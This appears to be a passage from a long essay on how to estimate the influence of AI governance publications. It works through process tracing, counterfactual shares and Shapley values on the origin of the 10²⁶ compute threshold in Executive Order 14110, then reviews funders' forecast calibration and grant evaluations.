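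Long, Green and colleagues describe the team's measures in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*. They surveyed 80 congressional staff about their use of research and coded the text of bills for references to it. A reference in a bill is much closer to a decision than a click is, but the programme could increase symbolic use of research without changing any policy. The programme also provides continuing help from people, so it resembles METR's private advice to companies more than METR's web page.

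### Why the results do not add up to one effect

It is tempting to combine these findings and conclude that a good story will get more officials to read a text, that readers will move a third of the way towards its conclusions, and that some of them will then act. But each figure comes from different people, who were looking at different material:

| Experiment | What officials received | What the researchers measured | When | Result |
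|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | An email with a story about AI | Clicks and webinar attendance | Late 2021, around the time of the email | 30% more than with a plain email |
| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | The result of one study | Expected effect of a programme | Minutes later | Moved 31% of the way |
| Vivalt and Coville | Higher estimates for cash transfers | Division of a small fund | In the same survey | 7.1 points more for cash transfers |
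| Hjort and colleagues, policy | A 45-minute session | Use of tax reminders | 15 to 24 months later | 10.3 points more among those attending |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | The result of their own city's trial | Adoption of the tested message | From 2021, mostly a year or more later | 27% adopted, with no control group |

More attention can mean less influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sober summary gets 100 officials to open a report and 10% of them act on it. An alarming subject line gets 130 to open it, but leads some to dismiss the report as hype, and only 5% act on it. The alarming version is opened by 30% more officials, but only 6 or 7 act on the report instead of 10.

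Policymakers' decisions can also differ from their beliefs. The American city staff knew that some messages worked but did not send them, and they kept some messages that had done badly. Somebody who measured only their beliefs would have expected their decisions to follow the results much more closely.

### What the experiments imply about one powerful reader

An average effect can hide very different responses. If the session in Brasília dissuaded no mayors from adopting the policy, it led about one in ten of those who attended to adopt it and made no difference to the rest. A strategy publication's influence may depend entirely on whether it persuades its most powerful reader, and an experiment on 1,818 mayors cannot show whether JD Vance or Elon Musk would be persuaded.

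The mayors are nonetheless the best comparison available, because they are elected leaders with authority over policy in their towns. Hjort and colleagues liken a mayor's role to that of a head of state. But a reminder letter is cheap and uncontroversial, and it helps a mayor raise money, whereas a pause in AI development would be expensive, face organised opposition and need the agreement of other countries. A text that argues for a pause should usually have an effect well below 10 points, even on a reader who pays close attention.

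Authors could learn more by experimenting on less famous members of their audience. A think tank that plans to brief several hundred congressional staff on a new scenario could randomly choose which offices to visit in the first month and which in the fourth. During the third month, an independent interviewer would hold bellwether interviews with both groups and ask about bills they were working on. Randomising by office rather than by person would stop briefed staff from spoiling the comparison by telling unbriefed colleagues in the same office what they had heard. Repeating the interviews six months after the first visits would show whether any difference lasted, but the think tank would need to leave some offices unbriefed throughout, because the second group would have had its briefing by then.

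Such a test can detect only fairly large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a proposal from 10% to 20%, the think tank would need about 200 people in each group. For a rise from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 in each group, or 7,600 in total, which is more than the number of state legislators in the United States. A 2-point rise could still matter a lot if the proposal is important enough, so failing to find an effect would not prove that the briefings were a waste of money.

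The experiments give an evaluator a starting probability for whether a text influenced a single powerful reader. If an official received the text's argument and later took a recommended step as easy as sending a letter, one in four is a reasonable first guess for the chance that the text made the difference. The guess should be lower if the idea was already popular or the official had many other reasons to act, and higher if the proposal was unusual and the official had previously opposed it.

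## From traces to a counterfactual claim

An evaluator can use an experiment on mayors to make a first guess about one text's influence, but then has to raise or lower that guess using evidence about the particular case. Political scientists do this with process tracing, and evaluators of public programmes often use a related method called contribution analysis. Both can make it more or less credible that a text contributed to a decision. A counterfactual claim also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the text, which usually leaves the text with much less credit.

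### Process tracing as arithmetic

Process tracing tests rival explanations of one case by asking what evidence each of them predicts. BetterEvaluation describes four kinds of test, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished in 1997:

- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that fits one explanation slightly better than its rivals, such as an official's praise for the text.
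- A hoop test looks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. For example, the official must have had access to the text before making the decision.
- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong, such as a bill that reproduces a typing error from the text.
- A doubly decisive test both confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete set of dated drafts might do this, with notes saying why each clause went in.

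The difference between the tests is easiest to see in likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the text contributed, divided by its probability if the text did not. To update a belief, the evaluator writes it as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, and 25% is odds of 1:3. The numbers in this table are invented:

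| Test | Chance of the evidence if the text contributed | Chance if it did not | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98 | 0.02 |

If an evaluator starts out 50% confident in the explanation, their confidence falls below 5% if it fails this hoop test but rises only to 62% if it passes. Finding a smoking gun raises their confidence from 50% to 97%, but failing to find one lowers it only to 41%, because most people who borrow an idea leave no such evidence.

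Andrew Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), treats passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient to affirm it. Evidence is rarely that decisive, and when it isn't, the type of test matters less than the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, took an earlier study by Fairfield on taxing economic elites and replaced its four kinds of test with explicit probabilities. This is more work, but it lets two evaluators who disagree see which probability they disagree about.

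Missing evidence should also be weighed by how likely the search was to find it. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's example that someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket holds none. Searching a president's speeches for a paper's title is a much less thorough check, since a speechwriter who used the paper had no reason to name it.

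### Contribution analysis

John Mayne developed contribution analysis to assess Canadian public programmes, according to Itad's *CDC Brief contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2019). BCcampus lists his six steps, which an evaluator could apply to a strategy publication like this:

1. Set out the question of cause and effect. "Did the paper contribute to this clause?" is manageable, whereas "Did it influence AI policy?" is not.
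2. Describe how the paper could have led to the clause, where that chain might have broken, and what else could explain the result. The chain might be that an adviser read the paper, put its proposal into a draft, and persuaded the lawyers to keep it.
3. Gather evidence on each link.
4. Write down the claim that the paper contributed, along with the best challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the claim is weakest.
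6. Revise the claim.

ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a brief on Mayne's method, lets an evaluator conclude that an intervention contributed to a result only if evidence confirms the chain of expected results and the evaluator has assessed the other factors. If another factor contributed significantly, the evaluator must recognise its share.

Contribution analysis is good at exposing gaps in a causal story, but it doesn't measure how likely the story is. A chain of four links, each 80% likely given the links before it, has only a 41% chance of holding, even though each link looks convincing on its own. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about which kinds of claim the method supports. Itad's brief combines the method with Bayesian updating, so the evaluator has to assign a probability to the final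 claim.

### Two thresholds and one paper

Two rules on training compute make a good test case. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, so it can serve as a rough test of which models deserve scrutiny.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the models and share the results of safety tests. The European Union's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission,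 evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.), dated 6 July 2023, might deserve some credit. Its 24 authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several think tanks and universities. In the main text, they proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. In an appendix on legal definitions, they wrote that they had no definite recommendation, but that one simple approach would be to cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ operations. They estimated in a footnote that this much compute would cost close to $100 million or more.

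Other people were making similar proposals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list most of the texts in this table, which shows what was public before the order:

| Date in 2023 | Text | Position on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | OpenAI's post on governing superintelligence | Suggested a threshold for capability or for "resources like compute" |
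| 25 May | Microsoft's blueprint for governing AI | Thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" |
| 6 July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Gave 10²⁶ operations as an example |
| 12 July | A Carnegie Endowment article calling for a national registry of large models | Supported a compute threshold |
| 29 September | A comment letter on American investment rules | Supported a compute threshold |
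| 9 October | *AI Systems of Concern* | Named compute as one possible indicator of a worrying system |
| 20 October | Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's paper on companies that rent out compute | Supported a compute threshold |

Two submissions to the government also belong on the timeline. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published its *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), which advised the White House science office on the most capable AI systems. On 19 September Alstott, a RAND researcher, gave the testimony *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) to a Senate subcommittee.

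### Rival explanations

Officials may have worked out the threshold for themselves. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former White House adviser on AI, describes a small team there that had already been reasoning about compute and scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's compute and its performance. That team had pushed for limits on chip exports to China, which took effect nine months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Since the team already saw restricting chips as a way to slow down China, it could easily have thought of using a count of operations to find dangerous models.

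The drafters could also have arrived at both thresholds without relying on any paper. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A drafter who wanted a round number above every existing model's total would choose 10²⁶, while one who wanted to include GPT-4 would choose 10²⁵.

The idea may instead have come from the companies, since OpenAI and Microsoft had both suggested compute thresholds in May, but the number probably did not. The lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2023) reports that, at a Senate hearing on 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the right threshold a critical question that many companies were still working to answer. This suggests that the industry had not yet settled on 10²⁶.

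RAND is the most direct rival. In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4 of the order, which contains the threshold. He also claims that the order includes all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Cruz fiercely opposed the order and presents it in the letter as a censorship plan, so his claim of overlap needs checking against the testimony and the order. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Even by this account, RAND was in direct contact with the drafters, and nobody has shown such contact for the published paper.

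Some advisers also moved into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy funded almost all of the centre's work and also supported the Horizon Institute, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. The article concedes that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

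These explanations may be compatible. *2019 Addendum* (Collier 2019) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that explanations that look like rivals can also operate together. If someone at RAND copied the figure from *Frontier AI Regulation* into a draft, then RAND and the paper both contributed, and evidence of RAND's involvement would not be evidence against the paper's influence.

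### What the record shows

The paper passes the most basic hoop test, because it appeared 116 days before Biden signed the order. That July version already contains the number. Pistillo and colleagues cite a version dated 7 November 2023, a week after the order, and an evaluator who opened only that version could not be sure that the number came first.

*Frontier AI Regulation* did not originate the idea of a compute threshold, because OpenAI and Microsoft had published it six weeks earlier. The EU did not copy its threshold from the paper either, since the two numbers differ by a factor of ten. The paper may have helped make compute thresholds respectable among EU policymakers, but that claim is vaguer, and hardly any evidence could contradict it.

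On one small point, the EU's AI Act resembles the paper more than the American order does. Anderljung and colleagues worried that somebody could take an open model that was just below a threshold and train it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the AI Act probably counts this further training towards the total, while the order left the matter unclear. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the Act, since any competent lawyer might have noticed the same loophole.

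The shared figure of 10²⁶ is weak evidence that the publication influenced the American order, because drafters who think in powers of ten had only two or three plausible numbers to choose from.

The similarities in wording are more interesting. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out the order's definition of the models it covers. That definition, like the paper, refers to models trained on "broad data" and to self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data. But the paper quotes this language from an earlier report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which the order's drafters could have used directly. Another similarity is harder to explain this way. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's include "permitting the evasion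 of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Two people are unlikely to arrive at that phrase independently. Unless an earlier document contains it, the match is nearly conclusive evidence that the paper's words reached the drafters, either directly or through an adviser. It is much weaker evidence that the paper led to the threshold, because the drafters could have borrowed its description of dangerous models for a rule they were going to write anyway.

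Other parts of the order suggest that somebody besides the paper's authors influenced it. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), another for computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The paper's appendix on thresholds proposes neither, and Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left specialised models out of their definition.

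Nobody has published doubly decisive evidence, such as an email from a drafter or two successive drafts with the threshold only in the later one. Such evidence may still turn up. The public can request Biden White House records starting in January 2030, though some will stay closed longer.

### From contribution to a counterfactual share

The hypothesis is that *Frontier AI Regulation* contributed to the threshold in the order. The probabilities that follow are invented to show the method.

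Suppose an evaluator knows only that the paper was prominent, covered the right subject and came out four months before the order. The evaluator gives the hypothesis a 25% chance, or odds of 1:3.

The evaluator next considers the shared phrase about deception. They would expect to find a match like this 30% of the time if the paper contributed to the threshold, and 10% of the time if it did not, since an adviser from the same circle might have brought the phrase. The likelihood ratio is 3.

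Then comes the number. If the paper contributed, there was an 80% chance that the order would use 10²⁶. If it did not, the chance was 40%, because there were few plausible numbers. The likelihood ratio is 2. Together:

1/3 × 3 × 2 = 2

The odds are now 2:1, so there is a 67% chance that the paper contributed.

That isn't yet the chance that it made a difference. Suppose that, if the paper did contribute, the order would still have had a 70% chance of including a similar threshold without it. The paper then made the difference in the remaining 30% of cases, and the counterfactual share is

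0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20.

An evaluator who is two-thirds sure that the paper contributed should therefore give only a one-in-five chance that the threshold depended on it. The 70% takes into account everything else that happened in 2023, including the White House's decision to write an order. It is not the chance that somebody would have given such a rule years beforehand. (For the disclosure law in the earlier example, the comparable figure is 25 out of 30, not 25%.)

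The answer also depends on what "similar" means. Almost any version of the order might have included some threshold, but perhaps a different one. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have required companies to report more models, while one of 10²⁷ might have left them with nothing to report for years. The paper could therefore have influenced the choice of number more than the existence of the rule, and an evaluator should calculate its share in each separately.

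### Traces that share an origin

Multiplying the two ratios assumed that the phrase and the number were independent evidence, which is probably wrong. If an adviser from the authors' circle brought the phrase to the White House, the same adviser could have brought the number. The second ratio should therefore measure only how surprising the number is to somebody who already knows about the phrase.

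Suppose that, given the phrase, the chance of seeing 10²⁶ if the paper contributed nothing rises from 40% to 60%. The second ratio then falls from 2 to 1.33, the chance that the paper contributed from 67% to 57%, and the counterfactual share from 0.20 to 0.17.

The error gets worse as the evaluator collects more traces. California's SB 1047 also used 10²⁶ when Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, but his staff could have copied the figure from the order, whatever the order's own source was. Once the evaluator has counted the order, the ratio for the bill should therefore be close to 1. Counting the bill as new evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Counting a second bill with the same number in the same way would raise the probability to 89%.

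The same problem can arise when documents have people in common. Gillian Hadfield worked on both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the Carnegie article that followed six days later. Tim Fist, another of the paper's co-authors, worked at the think tank that advised the White House science office in July. Lennart Heim, whom the paper thanks for feedback, later co-wrote the October paper on compute providers and the article by Pistillo and colleagues that lists all these proposals. A simple precaution is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each document or person to whatever came from it, and to count each separate starting point once.

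### Would another text have done the job?

The 70% in the calculation depends largely on replaceability. Similar proposals from the same period help estimate this because they show how soon a substitute might have appeared.

The table of public texts has six entries besides *Frontier AI Regulation*, and 161 days passed between the earliest of them and the order, so one appeared about every 27 days. If such texts arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is

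1 − e^(−days / average gap).

With 116 days between the paper's publication and the order, this gives a 99% chance that another text would have appeared in time. But a substitute also had to be good enough to have the same effect. If only one in six of the texts were good enough, the average gap between suitable texts is 161 days and the chance falls to 51%. A figure of 70% is therefore reasonable, but so are many others, and the evaluator should spend more time on which texts were equivalent than on the formula.

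*Frontier AI Regulation* may have had few substitutes. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier Design Choices and Constraints* calls it "the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation". Some of the apparent substitutes may also have depended on it. Hadfield could have written her Carnegie article without the paper, but she had taken part in the project behind it and might have written something different if she hadn't. The White House, however, would not have needed a substitute if its own officials or RAND already had the idea.

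Shared authors suggest that others could less easily have replaced the paper, but also that the group behind it could have spread the idea without it. The group may therefore account for much of the influence and the paper for little of it. The same was true of METR's web page on responsible scaling policies compared with METR's private advice.

Unpublished drafts are better evidence of influence than publication dates. An evaluator could ask the writers of each later text how much they had written by 6 July, and what they changed after reading *Frontier AI Regulation*. An article published six days after the paper was probably nearly finished when the paper came out. The White House's drafts matter even more. If a June draft already contained a threshold, the published paper could not have been the source. An unpublished version might have been, because the paper's authors had held a workshop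 on one.

Acceleration needs its own estimate, since "not in the order" does not mean "never". The paper probably did not change the date of the order, which Biden signed two days before an international AI summit in Britain. But without the paper, officials might have left the threshold out and added it later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the threshold was in force for just under 15 months. Suppose that the 30% chance of having no threshold in the order consists of a 20% chance that officials would have added one four months later and a 10% chance that they never would have. The paper's expected effect is then

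0.67 × (0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × 15) = 1.5 months

of a threshold in force. This is a more useful result than 0.20, because the evaluator can multiply it by the value of each month.

That value is open to dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. But California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, so an evaluator who counted only the months before Trump revoked the order would miss any good or harm the figure does there.

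### Dividing the credit

Asking what would have happened without one paper can give answers that look absurd when several causes combine. Sempere (2019, *Shapley values*) argues that Shapley values often work better than counterfactuals.

Suppose the threshold needed a paper to propose it, an adviser to carry it into the White House and an official willing to sign off on it. If any one of them had been missing, there would have been no rule. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of 100%, and the three effects add up to 300%. Now suppose two papers made the same proposal and either would have been enough. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though there would have been no rule if both had been missing.

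Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide the credit so that it always adds up to the total. Imagine the causes arriving one at a time, and give each the value that it adds on arrival. A cause's Shapley value is its average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit of cause i, n is the number of causes, S is a set of causes that arrived before i, |S| is the size of that set and v is the value that a set produces. The sum covers every set that leaves out i. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1.

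When three causes are all necessary, a cause adds something only if it arrives after the other two. That case has a weight of 2! × 0! / 3!, so each cause gets one third of the credit. When either of two causes would be enough, a cause adds something only if it arrives first. That case has a weight of 0! × 1! / 2!, so each gets one half.

The compute threshold may have been closer to a mixed case, in which a willing official was necessary but either the paper or an adviser could have supplied the proposal:

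| Case | Counterfactual effect | Total | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes, all necessary | 100% each | 300% | One third each |
| Two causes, either sufficient | 0% each | 0% | One half each |
| A necessary official, plus a paper or an adviser | Official 100%, paper 0%, adviser 0% | 100% | Official two thirds, paper and adviser one sixth each |

The counterfactual effect, unlike the Shapley value, is what would change if one cause were missing, so it suits a decision about whether to pay for that cause. A funder who knows that an adviser will make the proposal gains nothing by paying for the paper, even though the paper's Shapley value is one sixth. If the adviser has only a 70% chance of making the proposal, the paper adds, in expectation, 30% of the rule's value. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Davidmanheim, 2023) quotes the philosopher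 William MacAskill, who defends this measure because he thinks what matters is whether good is done, not who does it.

Shapley values divide credit for a past outcome, for example when sharing a prize among everyone who helped bring about a good law. EA Forum's *Shapley values* adds that they can prevent double counting by groups that ignore one another's part in a success. They are less helpful for deciding what to fund next. If a rule has three necessary causes, all cheap, and two are already in place, a funder who values the third at only one third of the rule's value may wrongly refuse to pay for it.

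Counterfactual reasoning can fail when several funders use it separately. If either of two papers would be enough to secure a rule, and each has a different funder, both funders may conclude that their paper is unnecessary and withdraw, and then the rule is not adopted. The remedy is to ask what would happen without either paper, which credits the pair with 100% of the rule's value. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a related problem, arguing that estimates of what a donation achieves often assume that benefits grow smoothly with the size of the effort. Laws do not work that way, since four papers may achieve nothing and a fifth may tip the decision. Dividing the law's value by five is therefore a poor guide to what a sixth paper would be worth.

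### Can anyone test such a claim?

Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without *Frontier AI Regulation*, so a sceptic can object that the 70% is made up, that no observation could show it to be wrong, and that multiplying it by other guesses only makes the result look scientific. An author who wants more credit can also choose a smaller number.

The objection holds for the exact figure, since no evidence could distinguish 0.20 from 0.17, and nobody should report either as a measurement. But *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* describes process tracing as a method of causal inference for single cases that researchers can only observe. With such a method, researchers can rule out some claims even when they cannot tell exactly which claim is right.

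Suppose that reasonable people put the chance that the paper contributed to the threshold between 40% and 80%, and the chance of a similar threshold without it between 50% and 90%. The counterfactual share then ranges from 4% (0.40 × 0.10) to 40% (0.80 × 0.50). Even at the top of that range, the threshold probably did not depend on the paper. Anyone who claims that it did has to say which of the limits is wrong and produce evidence, such as proof that officials had rejected a threshold before they read the paper.

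Evaluators can also make predictions before new evidence arrives. Someone who thinks the paper was influential could predict now that no White House draft from before July 2023 will contain a threshold, and that the phrase about deception will appear in the same draft as the number. Someone who credits RAND could predict that both arrived in a file from RAND. TASO warns that an evaluator who changes a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence should derive new predictions from it and test those too, or the result may be a "just so" story. If a June draft already contains the threshold, a defender of the paper may reply that its authors had circulated an earlier version. That is possible, but it is a new claim about private advice, and someone would have to find the earlier version and show who had received it.

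## Whether past evaluations can improve future estimates

If evaluators regularly predicted what a publication would achieve and later checked their predictions against the results, funders could learn how far to trust the next estimate. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To check this, evaluators have to write their forecasts down beforehand, because people who already know the result tend to misremember what they expected. The outcome also has to be something an outsider could look up later.

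Finally, there have to be enough forecasts. Suppose an evaluator makes ten predictions at 80% and only six come true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence. If only 60 out of 100 came true, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Some effects of a publication can meet these conditions. In July 2023, for example, an evaluator could have predicted that an American executive order would set a compute threshold by the end of the year, which one did in October. Evaluators can score predictions about citations, invitations to testify and adopted clauses in the same way. But nobody can score the estimate that there was a one-in-five chance the order would have had no such threshold without *Frontier AI Regulation*. Evaluators can therefore learn from these scores whether they overestimate how often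 governments adopt proposals, but not whether they overestimate what the proposals changed.

One way around this is to forecast the verdict of a panel that will study the case later. The forecast can be scored, but scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's opinion, so the forecast is only as reliable as the panel's judgment.

### What funders learned from scoring their forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the funder's first experiments with numerical predictions to early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined the record up to March 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them as true or false.

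He used the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast costs 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, about the same as untrained first-year participants in a well-known forecasting study, the Good Judgment Project.

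The score can be split into parts, which shows what went wrong:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen, and was about 0.25 here because roughly half of the predictions came true. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Prieto put it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Staff judged well how unsure they should be, but could rarely tell which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make. A funder choosing between two proposed reports needs resolution, because a calibrated forecaster who gives both a 50% chance does not help the funder choose.

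The predictions were well calibrated except for the eight made with more than 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. Although this is a small sample, eight events that each have a 90% chance would produce five or fewer successes only about 4% of the time, so there was probably some real overconfidence.

Prieto lists several weaknesses in the data. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 predictions were due but not yet scored, many because staff wait to score them until the grant comes up for renewal. Only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless to predict.

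The subjects of the predictions also limit what we can learn from them about influence. Many were about whether a grantee would hire staff or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. One was that a grantee would play a lead role in securing more than 20 promises from companies to go cage-free. Anyone can count the promises, but whether the grantee played "a lead role" is a judgment about its contribution, and the person who made that judgment had recommended the grant.

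GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, ran a similar check. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 of which had results. Events that GiveWell's researchers considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than expected, and events they considered likely happened somewhat less often. Among events given a 10–20% chance, for instance, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% happened.

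GiveWell thought the more useful lesson was about how to write questions. Its researchers had given a 60% chance that, by April 2023, their own analysis would rate a water programme above a certain level of cost-effectiveness. They had not updated the analysis by then, so they could not check the forecast. They also found that they and the organisations they fund were often too optimistic about timelines. Later in 2024, GiveWell began posting some forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with prizes for useful comments. When it announced the winners in February 2025, it said the commenters had provided types of information it had not seen before.

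For AI strategy, the most important outcomes may lie beyond the period either funder usually examines. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to learn from old forecasts of events at least ten years away, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that these forecasts were often too imprecise to judge.

### Grading grants in hindsight

Without forecasts to score, an evaluator can still look at what became of past projects. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for a fund that supports work on humanity's long-term future. He searched briefly for public information on each grant, at least two years after the fund had made it:

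| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six mystery grants, which received more than a third of the money, all succeeded too, the share would be 74%. Sempere himself puts the success rate at 30 to 40%. He first took a lack of public information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An evaluator who relies on web searches will make the same mistake with a report that officials read in private.

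The word "expected" is also a problem because Sempere judged success against expectations that nobody had recorded as numbers. The table therefore cannot show whether the fund's managers were overconfident.

Sempere's evaluation of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment shows the limits of public evidence. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos led to more researchers, donors or broader social change, which was still uncertain.

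He kept most of the verdicts private because a public failing grade could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. That was considerate, but if evaluators do this regularly, the published record will show a higher success rate than the true one.

### How far researchers disagree about value

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) then tested whether knowledgeable people agree on what research is worth. Six researchers connected with the effective altruism movement compared 15 works, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

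The participants largely agreed on how to rank the works but not on how much their values differed. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he thought the best work was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's values spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Leech was more consistent overall, but one pair of works differed in value by a factor of 10 by one route through the comparisons and 50,000 by another.

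The participants spent only an hour or two on the task, and more time would probably have helped. A better way of averaging might help too. Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* addresses the statistics of such comparisons, but statistical methods cannot remove an error that all the participants share.

A commenter signing as Gavin, presumably Leech, defended the enormous range by comparing one of the works, a short wiki entry, with *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue more than 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, these factors make a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. They describe the reach, subject and originality of the two works, but none is an estimate of what readers did differently.

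Six months later, Sempere gave six researchers the narrower task of valuing nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018, taking into account what would have happened without the money (Sempere 2022, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*). They valued the grants once using the same kind of comparison between pairs, and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant, and eventually with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, but in many cases one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

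After an hour of discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. For a $429,770 grant that supported GovAI's work at Oxford, all six final ranges overlapped. This is weak agreement, since one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere calls the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, because the researchers may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. A second group working independently would be a better check.

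He also tried to value GovAI by listing the steps through which it could reduce the risk from AI. He guessed a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder, and an increase of 5 percentage points in the chance of a good outcome thanks to GovAI:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 5 = 0.16 percentage points

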